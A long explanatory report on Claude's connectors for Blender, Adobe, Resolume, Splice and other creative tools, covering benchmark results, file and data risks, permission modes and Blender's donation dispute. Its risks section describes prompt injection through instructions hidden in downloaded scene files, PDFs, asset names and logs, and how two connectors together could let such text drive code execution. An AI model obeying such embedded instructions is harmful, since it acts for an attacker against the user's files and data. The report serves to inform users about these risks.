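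In Cowork, Claude can also go through the samples a user already has in a local Splice folder and sort them for a hardware sampler. Splice acknowledges that the connector "might not be for everyone" and has kept its ordinary search unchanged.

Claude's work ends once the sample is on the user's disk, because the Splice connector can't place it in a song. In November 2026, Splice released a test version of its own music program, Splice Create. According to Synthtopia's *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library* (2026), users can type or speak commands not only to find sounds but also to group drum tracks and apply effects.

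### Resolume: building a show

A VJ, or video jockey, plays visuals at a concert or club much as a DJ plays records. In Resolume Arena, the VJ arranges video clips in a grid called a composition. The rows are layers, which Arena blends into one picture, and the VJ can start a whole column of clips at once. A project in Resolume Wire is called a patch and is made of nodes that each do one thing, such as drawing a line or repeating a shape.

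Claude controls Arena through the program's REST API, a set of commands that other software sends the way a browser requests a web page. The MCP server turns Claude's tool calls into these commands. Resolume introduced the API before the connectors, partly so performers could control a show from a tablet or phone.

| Program | What Claude can do | What Claude can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Load clips; add and remove layers, columns, groups and effects; find videos in the wrong format | Set up the areas and screens of a stage; assign MIDI or keyboard controls; trigger cue points; apply presets; record the show |
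| Wire | Create and connect nodes; set their values; colour-code a patch; write shaders | Compile or render a patch; manage dashboard presets |

In Arena, Claude can fill a composition with clips, but the VJ still has to decide which part of the picture goes to which screen and set up the buttons and knobs for playing it. Claude can see only one deck (a page of clips) at a time, although it can switch between decks.

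Resolume shows a Wire patch that began with a request for a circle of 12 lines pointing inwards. After some follow-up prompts and about 10 minutes, the result was "basic but usable". Wire's API can make several changes as a single operation, which Resolume calls atomic. Atomic normally means that if one change fails, none goes through, so Claude doesn't leave a patch half rebuilt.

### Why Claude can't hit the beat

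Anthropic advertises control "in real time". This is true in that changes appear in the open program, but they may not appear in time with the music.

At 120 beats per minute, a beat lasts 0.5 seconds and a four-beat bar lasts 2 seconds. If a VJ asks for a new clip on the next beat and Claude takes 6 seconds to make the change, 12 beats will have passed and the clip will appear almost three bars late.

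Asking earlier works only if the delay is constant. If it varies between 4 and 9 seconds, the clip will appear 8 to 18 beats after the VJ's request, a range of two and a half bars. Pressing a button on a controller is far more predictable.

These delays are only examples. Resolume doesn't publish response times for Arena, and the 10 minutes for the Wire patch include several rounds of prompting. Claude's faster models, Sonnet and Haiku, might shorten the wait, but Resolume recommends the Opus models because they make fewer mistakes. Large compositions could also slow down the API until Resolume fixed the problem in version 7.26.1.

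Users can avoid the delay by having Claude set up the timing in advance. Arena can synchronize an animation with the tempo, make it respond to the sound, or move through the columns automatically. In one of Resolume's example prompts, Claude builds a looping sequence that shows the words "BREAK EVERY RULE TONIGHT" one after another. Arena controls the timing once the sequence is running, so Claude's speed doesn't affect it.

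Claude could still be useful during a show for changes that don't have to match the beat, such as preparing colder colours for the next song. But Resolume's examples for Arena cover building and checking compositions, and the company doesn't include any reports from VJs who have used Claude on stage.

### What musicians want to hand over

Musicians tend to be most positive when Claude does a job they dislike. In *Claudine*, Zeldman (2026) describes composing a chord progression and having Claude enter it in Apple's Logic Pro, which isn't part of the April release. This was faster than entering the chords by hand and produced fewer errors than Logic's automatic chord detection, which struggles with jazz. Zeldman stressed that a human still did the composing.

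Hacker News commenters discussing bschoepke's server expressed a similar preference, although the site attracts more programmers than a typical music forum. One wanted help with track layouts, synthesizer settings and sample searches, but not with producing a whole song. Another wanted to automate the weekly setup for playing at church. A third was open to help with mixing if the AI explained each change, such as why it had adjusted the piano before the bridge.

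Others rejected the idea altogether. One commenter, windowliker, said the point of making music was to make it oneself, and compared the server to a dishwasher. Supporters replied that people had once similarly dismissed drum machines and Ableton's own software. windowliker did not object to composing with algorithms, but argued that those composers understood their systems and could shape the results. A musician who uses an LLM hands over many decisions about the music.

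A developer of Ardour, a free music program, gave a different reason for adding MCP. The aim was to offer other ways to operate the program, especially for people with visual impairments who would rather speak than use a screen full of small controls.

Some musicians want less AI in their software. One reader responded to Schmahl's article by saying it was a "great time to stop using ableton". Kirn noted that Ableton didn't mention AI when presenting Live 13, and expected some readers to be pleased.

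## How well AI models perform in 3D and design software

Blender, Adobe and Trimble give no success rates for their connectors, but researchers have systematically tested AI models, mostly in Blender and in free programs for CAD and photo editing. In tests from late 2026, the best models nearly always produced something that ran, but they were much less reliable at getting positions, dimensions and the strength of an effect right.

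Only one of these studies clearly uses a server from the April release, the official Blender server. The others test similar work with different software, so their scores are better evidence about the models than about the connectors.

### Early systems that checked their own work

A model that writes Blender code without looking at the result can easily leave the back of a chair floating in the air. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LL3M*, tried to prevent this by dividing the work among several LLMs:

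1. GPT-4o split the request into parts, such as the legs, seat and back of a chair, and looked up Blender's documentation for each.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote and ran the code.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash looked at five rendered views and listed the faults it found.
4. Claude corrected the code, and Gemini checked new renders against the list.

The first version of an object took about 4 minutes and the automatic corrections about 6. After that, the user could ask for changes, which took 38 seconds each on average.

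The researchers made 17 objects with and without the documentation to measure its effect. With the documentation, the scripts used an average of 5.86 different advanced operations instead of 1.20 and caused 2.43 errors per object instead of 3.29. This supports Blender's decision to include tools for searching the manual in its connector. But advanced operations don't necessarily make a better object, and an LLM did the counting.

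The evidence for visual feedback is weaker because Lu and colleagues show its effect only in pictures. One example, a watering can, still had a detached side handle after the automatic corrections. About 59% of the users' edits needed a single instruction, and the rest needed three or four. Positioning objects was a common problem, such as putting an ice cream in a character's hand. The comparison with Ahuja's BlenderMCP also consists of pictures, so it doesn't measure the difference.

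*From Idea to Co-Creation* (Gao and Juluri, January 2026) described a similar system that used GPT-4.1 and Ahuja's community server. A planner kept a to-do list, an actor carried out the steps in Blender, and a critic looked at the scene data and a screenshot and suggested changes. The published examples are a birthday cake, a dining table and a car, all in a simple style with few polygons.

The later rounds looked better than the first, which served as the baseline. But after about three rounds, the models often stopped improving or got worse, and the actor sometimes ignored the critic. The paper mentions three human raters in one place and two in another. The results show that the method can work, but there were too few raters and examples to tell how often it does.

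### Training a small model to edit scenes

Both systems used existing models without further training. In November 2026, *BlenderFORGE*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the AI company SenseTime, described a way to train models for this work. The researchers took a Blender scene and automatically made a change, such as moving a chair, so that they knew the correct edit. The model received renders of the scene before and after the change. It then wrote code to make the edit, looked at a render of the result and tried again.

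The model first learned from recorded attempts by GPT-5.2 and from general exercises in coding and tool use. It then trained by reinforcement learning, making its own attempts and receiving a reward for getting closer to the target.

The test had 200 tasks for each of four kinds of edit: moving objects, changing shapes, adjusting lights and changing materials. The table shows the results for moving objects. A model that did nothing would score zero.

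| Model | Tasks with at least half of the error removed | Tasks with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 40.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.8% | 27.1% |

The trained model, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not GPT-5.2. Both are older models, so the table doesn't show how the trained model compares with the leading models of late 2026.

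Some untrained models left the scene further from the target than it was at the start. In the median task, untrained Qwen3-VL-8B made the distance about 21 times as large. After training with both recorded attempts and reinforcement learning, it removed at least half of the error in 36% of tasks, compared with 24% using recorded attempts alone and 8.5% using reinforcement learning alone.

*BlenderFORGE* describes two common failures in the untrained models. They misjudged how a difference between two pictures translates into Blender's coordinates, and they lost track of the goal as screenshots accumulated in the conversation. Some stopped while the pictures were still clearly different.

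### Three measures of success

The easiest test of a model is whether its script runs without error, but a script that runs can still leave a 5 cm gap between a table's legs and its top.

A tester can catch that gap by comparing the result with a reference, such as a finished model or picture. This gives a precise score, but it can penalize a good table for differing from the reference.

Satisfying a professional is a separate matter. A game artist may reject a good-looking model of a table because it has too many polygons, and a furniture maker may reject it because the joints wouldn't hold. Both will want a file they can edit. Even on whether two pictures match, measurements often differ from human judgement. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements with a measure of colour difference on 913 pairs of images, and the two agreed on 73%.

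Professional judges are expensive, so few studies use them. Many use another AI model instead, which can be far too lenient. Yang and colleagues tested the judging method of PSBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for Photoshop. The AI judges passed 84% of correct edits, but also 55% of edits at half the right strength and 58% at triple the right strength. An image generator that never opened Photoshop passed at least 86% of the hard tasks by drawing new pictures.

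### Building scenes in Blender

*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest test of Blender work. It has 223 briefs for projects such as renovation proposals, product launches and classroom models. Thirteen AI models each attempted every brief once, using MCP tools for Blender. GPT-5.6 Terra then judged the results by inspecting the Blender files and eight new renders of each scene. It checked 2,651 yes-or-no criteria and rated the overall quality.

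| Model | Overall score out of 100 | Briefs with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.9 | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.0 | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.0 | 5.4% |

The last column is probably more useful to someone who needs a finished scene. A brief has about 12 criteria, and even the best model missed at least one in more than half of the briefs. The judge and two of the top three models come from OpenAI, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

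*VibePrevisBench* (November 2026) tested eleven models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5, on building animated scenes by writing and running code in Blender 5.2. The models could render previews and revise their work. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.7, GPT-6.1 Sol 76.1, Gemini 4 Argon 75.0 and Opus 5.5 74.1. Opus 5.5 led the automatic scene checks when the brief was based on photos.

The models tend to fail on the same things, so picking the best of all 11 results for every task would raise the score only to 80.6. Prices differ much more than scores. GPT-6 Astra cost $32.59 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 98% of Astra's score for about $7.

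### Mechanical parts

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of a model and an agent program in FreeCAD, a free parametric CAD program. The 100 tasks required editable designs with their construction steps, much like the designs Claude makes in Fusion. Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, had the highest average score, 61.0%. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex scored 56.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.8%, both too close to Opus 5.5's score to settle which model is best.

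| Task | Number | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a written description | 30 | 50.9% | 49.5% |
| Build a part, then make a changed version | 30 | 39.7% | 36.5% |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 40 | 84.7% | 62.6% |
| All tasks | 100 | 61.0% | 50.9% |

Almost all of the progress from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was in reading drawings. The scores for changed versions are low partly because a model had to get both the original and the new version right. Even so, five of these tasks were not solved by any of the 13 systems.

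Of the 1,300 attempts, 393 scored zero. Of those, 359 produced a CAD model with the wrong shape, structure or dimensions, and only 30 ended in an error or produced no file.

Each attempt received one score for its geometry, g, and another for its dimensions, s, both between 0 and 1. The final score combines them so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other:

score = 2 × g × s ÷ (g + s)

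Fable 5.1 built a connector with all 44 dimensions correct, but its geometry scored only 0.265, so the final score was 2 × 0.265 × 1 ÷ 1.265, or about 0.42. For large parts, each wrong or missing dimension lowers the dimension score by 0.1, so Opus 5.5 scored zero on a complicated plate even though it got 74 of 86 dimensions right. Fable 5.1 built the same plate almost perfectly.

On 85 of the 100 tasks, no system got a perfect score, so an average of 61% doesn't mean that 61% of the parts were ready to use. But an engineer could probably have repaired some of the parts that scored zero.

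The benchmark also can't guarantee that a part will behave properly when someone changes it later, the problem with the mounting plate whose hole spacing was a fixed number. It doesn't test whether parts work together either. Chen and colleagues point to a separate benchmark, CAD-bench, which tests this for threaded parts and gears but has only 17 tasks.

The work was fairly slow. Opus 5.5 took 33 minutes per part on average and cost roughly $5.75 per part, while GPT-6 Astra took 14 minutes and cost roughly $3.20.

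### The right tool, but the wrong amount

People who want a photo edited usually ask for a warmer or moodier picture rather than naming a tool, and the editor has to decide how far to go. Yang and colleagues tested this with 500 tasks in the photo programs darktable and RawTherapee, the image editor GIMP, the drawing program Inkscape, and Blender. They made each target image by applying known settings to a starting image, so every task had a definite answer.

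| What the model received | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The tools and the exact settings | 100% | 100% |
| The target image and the names of the tools | 13.4% | 19.0% |
| Only the target image | 6.8% | 13.4% |

These figures are for models that wrote their edits as a list of settings, which is close to how Claude uses Adobe's connector. When the models were given the names of the tools, switching to a mouse and keyboard raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score to 33% but left Opus 5.5's at 14%.

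To pass, an edit had to remove at least three quarters of the colour difference between the starting image and the target, and leave a difference of no more than 4 units. If the two images were 12 units apart, an edit that left a difference of 3 would pass and one that left 4 would fail. Many customers would be less strict. Models did about equally badly on 160 real edits that photographers had shared, so the test edits weren't unrealistic.

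The models also rarely checked their work. They could render four versions, but Opus 5.5 stopped after the first in 99.8% of the tasks where it knew the tools, and GPT-6.1 Sol always did. When the researchers made them use all four rounds, Opus 5.5 rose from 13% to 30% and GPT-6.1 Sol from 19% to 50%. A user with a reference picture could try asking Claude to compare its result with the picture and revise it several times.

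Adobe's skill for batches of photos partly avoids the problem by using fixed settings and a preview, but a dark photo and a bright one may need different amounts of adjustment.

### Which errors a model can see

Looking at a render helps catch large, visible mistakes. Claude could have caught the solid blue rectangle in Duke's trial this way, but not the wrong polygon count in Blender's Classroom test.

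Many errors fall in between. In one scene from Fang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra placed two people in a soybean field who looked fine from the chosen camera but vanished when the judge viewed the scene from the side. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol left a person floating just above the lawn they were meant to be lying on.

| Error | Does a render show it? | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| A missing part or a completely wrong colour | Usually | None needed |
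| An object that looks right only from the front | Only from another angle | Render several views |
| A small gap between a body and the ground | Sometimes, from a low angle | Measure the distance |
| An effect at half the right strength | Often too subtle for the model | Compare colour values with a reference |
| A hole 1 mm out of place | Rarely | Read the dimensions |
| A fixed number where a formula should be | No | Change a dimension and see what moves |

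Seeing more views of an object doesn't help every model recreate it. *3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on recreating 100 objects in Blender with different amounts of access to the originals. The scores below measure how similar the copies were in shape to the originals, with 1 the best possible score.

| Access to the original | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax M3 |
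|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Four pictures | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Any view the model chose | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Any view, plus measurements | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Camera control helped the two Claude models a lot, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 did worse with it than with four fixed pictures. Poor screenshots were part of the reason. In a smaller test with ten objects, MiniMax M3's score rose from 0.37 to 0.61 when the researchers automatically corrected the view before each screenshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to look around very little and stop early.

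Every model did best when it could also take measurements. In another test with ten objects, Opus 5 received the dimensions of each object and its parts along with four pictures, and the average error in shape fell by 44%. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with colours when they gave Opus 5.5 the difference between the two images in numbers, which raised its score from 13% to 34%. The open models they tested also improved with numbers, but barely improved with a picture of the same difference.

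This suggests a practical way to use the Blender connector. Claude can write a script that measures whether a table leg touches the tabletop, which is more reliable than judging from a screenshot.

Looking at more images doesn't guarantee a better result either. In Fang and colleagues' test, Seed2.1 Pro looked at 34 images per brief and scored 51.3, while GPT-6 Astra looked at 15 and scored 79.9. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could find and fix a floating vase in the game engine Unreal by looking from several angles. The system still left some objects colliding, and the paper gives no success rate.

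It may also be better to make several versions of an edit than to keep correcting one. In *EditAgent* (2026), professional Photoshop editors compared AI image edits without knowing how each was made. Excluding ties, they preferred the results of a parallel search, which explores several options at once, to those of step-by-step refinement in 78.5% of comparisons.

### What this means for the connectors

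Liu and colleagues come closest to testing a released connector, because they gave the models full access to Blender through the official server. But the models worked in command-line programs rather than Claude's desktop application, and they had a finished object to look at and measure. Someone who asks Claude for a new chair usually has only a description or a photo, so Opus 5 would probably score lower than 0.93 on that kind of request.

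None of these studies tests the connectors for Adobe, Fusion, SketchUp, Affinity, Ableton, Splice or Resolume, but some of the results should still apply to them. If Claude misjudges a distance in FreeCAD or the strength of an effect in darktable, it will probably make similar mistakes in Fusion and Affinity, where it also has to choose the numbers itself. The studies don't measure how often a connector loses a file between two steps, times out or lacks a necessary tool. They also don't cover sound, which would need a different kind of measurement.

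The test conditions differ from ordinary use in ways that could make the results better or worse than a designer would get. Many of the models ran at high or maximum reasoning effort and had plenty of time. In Fang and colleagues' test, Opus 5 made an average of 155 tool calls per brief, and a designer might not want to wait for that many. But the models in the late 2026 benchmarks worked alone, whereas a designer can stop Claude after the first wrong step and point out the mistake, such as a floating chair.

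## Risks to files, data and accounts

Blender warns that its MCP server runs LLM-written code "without any guards in place" to stop the code from deleting the user's data or sending it elsewhere. It recommends using a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) or a system without sensitive information.

A script in a virtual machine can normally reach only the files the user has put there. It can still damage those files, or send them out if the virtual machine has internet access. Working this way is also inconvenient for artists, because 3D programs often run slowly in a virtual machine that can't make full use of the graphics card.

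### Why running code is riskier

A Python script in Blender can read, delete or upload a folder of contracts, because Blender usually has the same access to the disk and the internet as the person using it. Adobe's cropping tool can crop a picture badly, but it can't open that folder. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* notes that local MCP servers have the same permissions as any other program on the computer.

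Cowork runs Claude's own code in an isolated environment, but a script that Claude sends to Blender runs outside that environment, inside Blender on the user's computer.

The same concern applies to Fusion, which also runs Python locally. Affinity runs JavaScript and may be more restrictive, since the script in rabidgremlin's trial could only open files on the desktop. SketchUp's scripts run on cloud servers, away from the user's disk. The other connectors offer fixed functions.

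### Mistaken edits and deletions

Suppose an artist asks Claude to clear old test renders out of a project folder. Claude writes a script that deletes every image more than a month old, including the final renders of a finished film. Blender's undo command can't restore them because it reverses changes to the scene, not file deletions.

This could happen with Blender or Fusion. In Affinity and Resolume, Claude is more likely to spoil something inside the open project, such as a layer or an effect. Adobe's connector and SketchUp produce new files, so the original normally survives, although Adobe's planned local access will let Claude change the project itself. The Ableton connector only searches, and Splice can't damage a song, but a misunderstood request to Splice could use up paid credits.

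### Private material leaving the computer

Private material can leave the computer even when a connector works as intended. If a designer asks Claude to check the wall thickness of an unreleased product in Fusion, the dimensions and any screenshots go to Anthropic. Sending them may break a confidentiality agreement with the client.

Every connector sends data to Claude, but the amount varies. With Ableton, it is mostly the user's question and passages from a manual. With Adobe, the whole picture or document also goes to Adobe. In Cowork's cloud sessions, any local files Claude opens are processed on Anthropic's servers. New tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run this way since 6 October 2026. With Blender, a faulty or malicious script could also send files to someone else.

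### Instructions hidden in a file

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text in a file or web page to make an AI model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an artist might download a free Blender scene and ask Claude to explain how it works. If a text block in the scene contains instructions for AI models, Claude might follow them as if they came from the artist.

A post on the Unity game engine's forum, *Is it just me or are developers not doing enough risk assessment*, describes the same problem with a similar server. An AI model that can run code also reads asset names, scene files and error logs, any of which could contain such text. The server required no login, and the post warns that another AI agent on the same computer might be enough to expose the user.

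According to Anthropic, an attack is possible only if Claude is able both to read material from outside the user's trusted sources and to do something harmful. The connectors for Blender, Fusion and Affinity can meet both conditions when a project comes from a stranger. Adobe's connector can meet them when a PDF comes from a stranger, though its fixed tools limit the damage. SketchUp's connector has no tool for opening existing files, and those for Ableton and Splice can do little harm by themselves.

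Connectors can be dangerous in combination. If the Adobe and Blender connectors are both on in the same conversation, Claude could read a malicious PDF through Adobe and then follow its instructions through Blender. Users can reduce this risk by switching on only the connectors they need.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse injected instructions and scans untrusted content for them. It still describes the chance of a successful attack as "non-zero".

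### More account access than the task needs

A freelancer might sign in to Adobe to resize one banner, using an account that also holds other clients' work. Adobe's connector can find and share files, so a misunderstood request could expose the wrong client's work.

The risk of Claude having more access than a job requires mainly concerns Adobe, SketchUp and Splice, which use online accounts, and Fusion, where Claude can list the user's projects. Anthropic says Claude gets no more access than the user has, but that can be far more than the job needs. According to Anthropic's *User terms*, if a connector doesn't specify which permissions it needs, Claude requests those published by the service's login system, and these may be broader than necessary.

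Users can avoid the problem by using Adobe as a guest, but they lose access to some tools. For other hosted connectors, they can choose an account that holds only the current project. Anthropic encrypts the digital keys it stores for these accounts and deletes them when the user disconnects. Desktop extensions keep their credentials on the user's computer.

### What Claude asks before it acts

Each tool has its own permission setting, but the result also depends on which mode Claude is in. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives these combinations:

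| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without an automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless an automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

Auto is becoming the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so "Needs approval" may not always prompt the user. Enterprise accounts mostly start in Manual. "Always ask" prompts the user every time, but Anthropic is still rolling it out.

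Permission to use a code-running tool covers every script it runs. An artist who chooses "Always allow" for "execute_blender_code" while renaming objects has also allowed a later script that deletes files. Blender's server has two tools that run Python, so anyone who wants to approve each script has to set both to "Always ask". If both were blocked, Claude could still inspect a scene and search the manual.

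Claude Opus 5 averaged 155 calls per brief in Fang and colleagues' test. Approving each one would take about 26 minutes in total, at ten seconds per call, and someone who can't read Python wouldn't learn much from the scripts.

Auto mode is meant for people who don't want these interruptions. In Claude Code, it checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Such a check seems more likely to catch a script that uploads files to an unknown address than one that deletes the wrong renders, because the user did ask for renders to be deleted. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions and recommends supervising important work closely.

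Cowork needs the user's permission before it permanently deletes files. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this safeguard covers files that a script deletes from inside Blender, so relying on it there is risky. The safeguard doesn't apply when Claude operates the computer by clicking and typing.

### Settings for companies and interactive connectors

Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone, and members can't override a block. For example, an owner could let Claude search a file library but not change it. Owners can also limit a connector to certain groups, as Anthropic explains in its training material.

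Some defaults are stricter for companies. In Cowork, members can't permanently approve tools that make changes unless an owner permits it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. A tool counts as making changes unless its developer has labelled it read-only. Owners can also send records of tool calls, file access and approvals to their security software.

File transfers through connectors are off by default on both company plans. This setting will matter more as the feature spreads. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November that file uploads would be "rolling out soon".

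The interactive connectors upgraded in November are on by default whenever the underlying connector is on, and they use the permissions the user has already granted. Anthropic doesn't support purchases through the views shown in a conversation. KIberblick notes that people who have permanently allowed a connector's actions won't see a confirmation when Claude edits something in the embedded app. It also found no explanation from Anthropic of what information about the conversation such an app can get.

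### Backups

A backup is the best protection against a bad edit that nobody notices in time. Anthropic recommends backing up important files and giving Claude a dedicated working folder. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, written for the college's staff and students, advises connecting only the folders a task needs.

By default, Blender keeps one earlier copy of a project when it saves. If Claude's script saves twice, the second save replaces that copy, and the version from before Claude started is gone. It is safer to save the project under a new name first and keep another copy somewhere Blender can't write to. An online storage service with version history also works, but syncing alone may delete the online copy too. In Fusion, the undo tool is no substitute for a saved version of the design.

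### What Anthropic and Adobe keep

Anthropic logs the inputs and results of tool calls. These can include object names, scripts and measurements from a project. Its rules for conversations depend on the account:

| Claude account | Used to train Claude? | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, with training allowed | Yes, but not raw content from connectors | Up to five years |
| Personal, with training off | No, apart from feedback the user submits | 30-day retention period |
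| Team or Enterprise | No | Cloud sessions in the member's Claude account; local Cowork sessions on the member's computer |

Anthropic describes training on personal accounts as opt-in. Users can check their choice under "Model Improvement" in their privacy settings. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, and it promises in *Updates to our consumer terms* not to use deleted conversations for future training.

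Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* excludes raw connector content, from both local and hosted servers, from training data, but not material the user copies into the conversation. A screenshot that Fusion returns should be exempt, but it may not be if the user pastes it into the chat. Claude's description of the design could probably also become training data, because it is not raw connector content.

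If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation, except raw connector content, for up to five years.

On its support page for the connector, Adobe doesn't state how long it keeps uploads from guests or account holders, and it doesn't mention AI training. In June 2024, after customers protested against a change to its general terms, Adobe promised not to train generative AI on their work unless they submitted it to Adobe Stock, its marketplace for images and video. That promise predates the connector and doesn't cover how long Adobe keeps a guest's photo.

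Connected services handle data under their own terms, so Anthropic's privacy settings don't control what Adobe does with data it receives. A user who attaches a photo to the chat and then uploads it again through Adobe's file picker has given it to both companies.

### Reported incidents

Neither the companies' pages nor the press coverage cited here reports any of the nine connectors destroying or leaking a user's work. This is only weak evidence that the connectors are safe, because an artist who loses a folder to a bad script may never report it, and may not realize that the script was to blame.

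Ahuja's community project for Blender, which is separate from the official server, has a documented security flaw. According to *CVE-2026-10661* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker on another computer could exploit the way the project's server handled image addresses. The method is public, but the entry contains no report of anyone using it.

A fix is available, but the entry identifies the affected code by revision rather than version number, so people who installed the project some time ago can't easily tell whether they need the fix.

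## The dispute over Anthropic's donation to Blender

On the day it released the connectors, Anthropic became a Corporate Patron of Blender, at €240,000 a year. Many users objected. Three days later the Blender Foundation, which maintains the program, apologized for not consulting more of its contributors and changed the patronage to a one-time donation.

### From patron to one-time donor

The Blender Development Fund collects donations from individuals and companies to pay for work on the program. Corporate Patron is its highest published level, according to GameFromScratch's *Blender’s New Corporate Patron*. Blender planned to spend Anthropic's money on core development, including the Python API that the Claude connector depends on.

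The next day, Thacker described reactions ranging from "this is a smart move" to "I will never donate to you again". 80 Level's *Blender CEO On Anthropic Funding* reported that one user called the donation "bloody money". Blender users were already arguing about generative AI, which produces new pictures, 3D models, text or code. Andrew Price, who made a well-known tutorial on modelling a doughnut in Blender, had publicly supported generative AI.

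Francesco Siddi, the Foundation's chief executive and chairman, at first defended the decision. Siddi said on a Blender livestream that the money would help Blender as software and that "this is not an AI takeover". Siddi and the co-presenter, Pablo Vazquez, said the donation had "no strings attached", like the donations from Meta. Siddi accepted that people had every right to criticize the decision, but urged them to keep donating as individuals because this helps Blender stay independent.

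On 1 May, after talking to its team and several community contributors, the Foundation ended Anthropic's membership but kept the money. Anthropic supported the change and revised its announcement the same day. In *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies*, Siddi (2026) apologized for not hearing more views from contributors before the original decision, but not for taking Anthropic's money.

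Siddi compared the new arrangement to how other open-source organizations had handled such gifts, but didn't name any. One possible example is the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used server software and had announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic on 7 April.

Blender also toned down its original announcement. The Foundation was first "happy to announce" the patronage, but in the current version it just announces it, below a notice about the change. By 4 May, Anthropic's logo was no longer on the fund's website.

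Replying to Blender on Mastodon, a social network, the user kiwitb wrote that the right thing to do was not to take the money. Another user, o76923, asked what had changed inside the organization to make it handle this so badly. The leadership had changed a few months earlier. According to the Blender Foundation, the previous chairman, Ton Roosendaal, moved to a new supervisory board in 2026, and three new members joined Siddi on the main board. There is no evidence that these changes affected the decision.

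### How much money it was

Thacker estimated that €240,000 a year would pay about four full-time developers, and that each Corporate Patron provides around 7% of Blender's funding. The second estimate fits the accounts, since €240,000 would be 7.7% of the €3.1 million total income for 2024 that Roberts (2025) gives in *Blender Foundation reports higher donations but warns of low reserves*.

The Foundation had good reason to want the money. It made a loss in 2024, its reserves were below its target of three months' costs, and it planned to look for more corporate donors.

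But it also had a lot to lose, because more than half of its income came from individuals. Individual membership starts at €5 a month, or €60 a year. If 4,000 people paying that amount had cancelled, the loss would have matched a year of Anthropic's patronage.

Siddi's statement doesn't give the size of the single donation. If Anthropic gave €240,000, the donation would pay four developers for one year, whereas the membership could have paid them for as long as Anthropic renewed it.

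### What a patron gets

Corporate members get publicity and can comment on Blender's development roadmap. According to CGPress' *Netflix Animation Studios joins Blender Development Fund as Corporate Patron*, they also have contacts on the Blender Foundation's board and in its development teams, and take part in discussions about the yearly grant plan. The Foundation offers this kind of access to companies that give €6,000 a year or more, not only to the largest donors.

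| | Corporate Patron | Single donor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | At least €240,000 a year | One payment |
| Logo on the fund's website | Yes, if both sides want it | Removed in Anthropic's case |
| Contact with the board | Yes | No formal relationship |
| Discussions about grants and the roadmap | Yes | No formal relationship |
| Vote on what Blender develops | No | No |

Under the Blender Foundation's *Funding Policy*, donors get no decision-making power, and a company joining the fund doesn't mean Blender endorses its products or aims. The Foundation makes the final decisions on developer grants, and Blender's top five contributors check those decisions.

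According to the same policy, a large donation can speed up existing plans or add to them. CG Channel's *Blender Development Fund* reports, for example, that Wacom, which makes drawing tablets, raised its contribution by €210,000 a year in a partnership to develop Blender for Android tablets. A donor can therefore help pay for work that benefits its own business, even without a vote. Work on the Python API would similarly benefit Anthropic, though it would also help every studio that writes its own Blender scripts.

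### Training on artists' work

Many of the objections had little to do with Blender's rules for donors. In *Anthropic AI funding Blender*, a discussion on the forum of the free game engine Godot, one person accused AI companies of "stealing from artists and coders all around the world" and then paying "some pocket money for the artist's tool". Another argued instead that it was only fair for Anthropic to pay if it had trained its model on Blender's source code.

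Siddi's assurance that the money was unconditional concerns what Anthropic might do to Blender in the future, whereas these artists were angry that AI companies had already trained on their work. Blender's open code doesn't resolve their complaint either, because it prevents a donor from owning the program but doesn't determine whether a company had the right to train on someone's pictures or code.

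The comparison with earlier donors is more relevant. *Anthropic's patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation* (Thacker, 2026) quotes Siddi as seeing Anthropic as "no different" from the other large corporations in the fund, while respecting that many people disagree. Google and Meta also develop AI models, so someone who accepts their donations but rejects Anthropic's needs to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that AI is Anthropic's main business but only part of theirs. The donations from Google and Meta had also been controversial, and for critics who opposed those too, the comparison just shows that Blender had made the same mistake before.

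### Jobs and energy use

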